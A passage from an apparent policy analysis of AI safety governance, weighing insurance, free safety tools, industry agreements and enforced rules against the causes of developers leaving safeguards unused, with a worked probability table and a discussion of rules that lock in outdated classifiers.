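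The main difficulty is setting the price. In the example, the insurer has to know that the filter halves the risk, but no one has the data on AI catastrophes to work that out. If the insurer guesses that the filter removes only a tenth of the risk, the discount falls from $50 million to $10 million. Insurance therefore depends on independent tests of the safeguards. It would probably work sooner for hacking, where losses are frequent enough to provide data, than for biological weapons.

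### Remedies aimed at the wrong cause

A remedy can look helpful but change nothing if it doesn't address the cause. A year after the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a safety framework that other developers could adapt, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba still had no framework. If they had lacked only a template, at least one of them would probably have used it. A template helps companies that don't know how to write a framework, but these three may have seen no reason to have one.

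Free filters would have done little about Grok's sexual images of adults, because xAI already knew how to restrict its image generator and its owner objected to the restrictions. Persuasion doesn't help when a developer already believes the danger is real. Another report on catastrophic risk is unlikely to make Anthropic restore its promise to pause, because it dropped the promise over what competitors were doing. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would give Mistral, whose chief executive calls extreme risks science fiction, a chance to catch up.

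Fines can also fail to address the cause. If a regulator had fined xAI in early 2025 for its placeholder framework, two or three safety staff would have worked on a better document, perhaps taking time away from the filters. A deadline that gave the company six months to build a team would have suited the cause better.

### Choosing without a certain diagnosis

Policymakers usually have to act before they know the cause. Suppose the evidence suggests a 50% chance that a developer leaves a measure unused because of competition, a 30% chance that disbelief is the cause, and a 20% chance that the developer lacks the capacity. If each remedy fully removes the causes it addresses, an agreement among rivals has a 50% chance of working and free tools have a 20% chance. A rule with large enough fines has an 80% chance because it addresses both competition and disbelief. Combining the rule with free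 tools is certain to work because together they address all three causes.

These figures assume that each case has only one cause. Suppose instead that some cases have two causes, each sufficient on its own. Competition is the only cause in 30% of cases, disbelief in 15% and weak capacity in 10%. Competition and disbelief occur together in 20%, competition and weak capacity in 15%, and disbelief and weak capacity in 10%.

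| Remedy | Works if only one cause is present | Works if some cases have two causes |
|---|---|---|
| Free tools | 20% | 10% |
| Evidence of danger | 30% | 15% |
| Agreement among rivals | 50% | 30% |
| Agreement and free tools | 70% | 55% |
| Enforced rule | 80% | 65% |
| Enforced rule and free tools | 100% | 100% |

Remedies that address a single cause lose the most effectiveness. Free tools and evidence of danger each work half as often as before. The enforced rule still works about four fifths as often, because it removes one of the three pairs completely. Competition is present in 65% of cases, but an agreement alone works in only 30%.

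Real remedies are less reliable. If the regulator enforces the rule only six times in ten and developers otherwise ignore it, the rule's success rate in the first column falls from 80% to 48%, slightly below that of an agreement everyone keeps. An agreement would also do worse without verification.

A charity or an industry body can't pass laws, so it has to choose among the gentler remedies. In the example, knowing the cause could raise its chance of success from 50% to 100% when only one cause is present. A government that can combine a rule with practical help needs the diagnosis less, but could still use it to avoid burdening companies that would have acted anyway.

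### Rules that fix a poor measure in place

The most serious objection to enforced rules is that they can force developers to use an outdated measure. Suppose a legislature had required developers in early 2025 to run separate classifiers on requests and answers, which was the best published design at the time. Within a year, Anthropic had a design that was harder to break and far cheaper to run. Developers would have had to keep using the worse system until legislators amended the law.

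China's chatbot standard is a milder example of the problem. Developers have built their testing around its list of risks, which includes little about weapons or loss of control. A company with limited staff will work on the risks that inspectors check.

A law can instead require a result, such as a filter that withstands skilled attackers for a set number of hours, and let each developer decide how to achieve it. The EU did this for marking AI-generated content. But this approach requires an agreed test, which the field doesn't yet have for misuse safeguards, and developers may learn to pass a fixed test without becoming safer. To prevent that, regulators would have to change the attacks regularly, much as FAR.AI keeps some of its attacks secret.

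The objection applies much less to governance, because the case for having a senior risk officer, an internal auditor and whistleblower protections has hardly changed in decades, while the best design for a classifier changes within months. Legislators could require these governance measures now with little risk of choosing the wrong version, and leave classifier design to a regulator that can update its requirements every few months.
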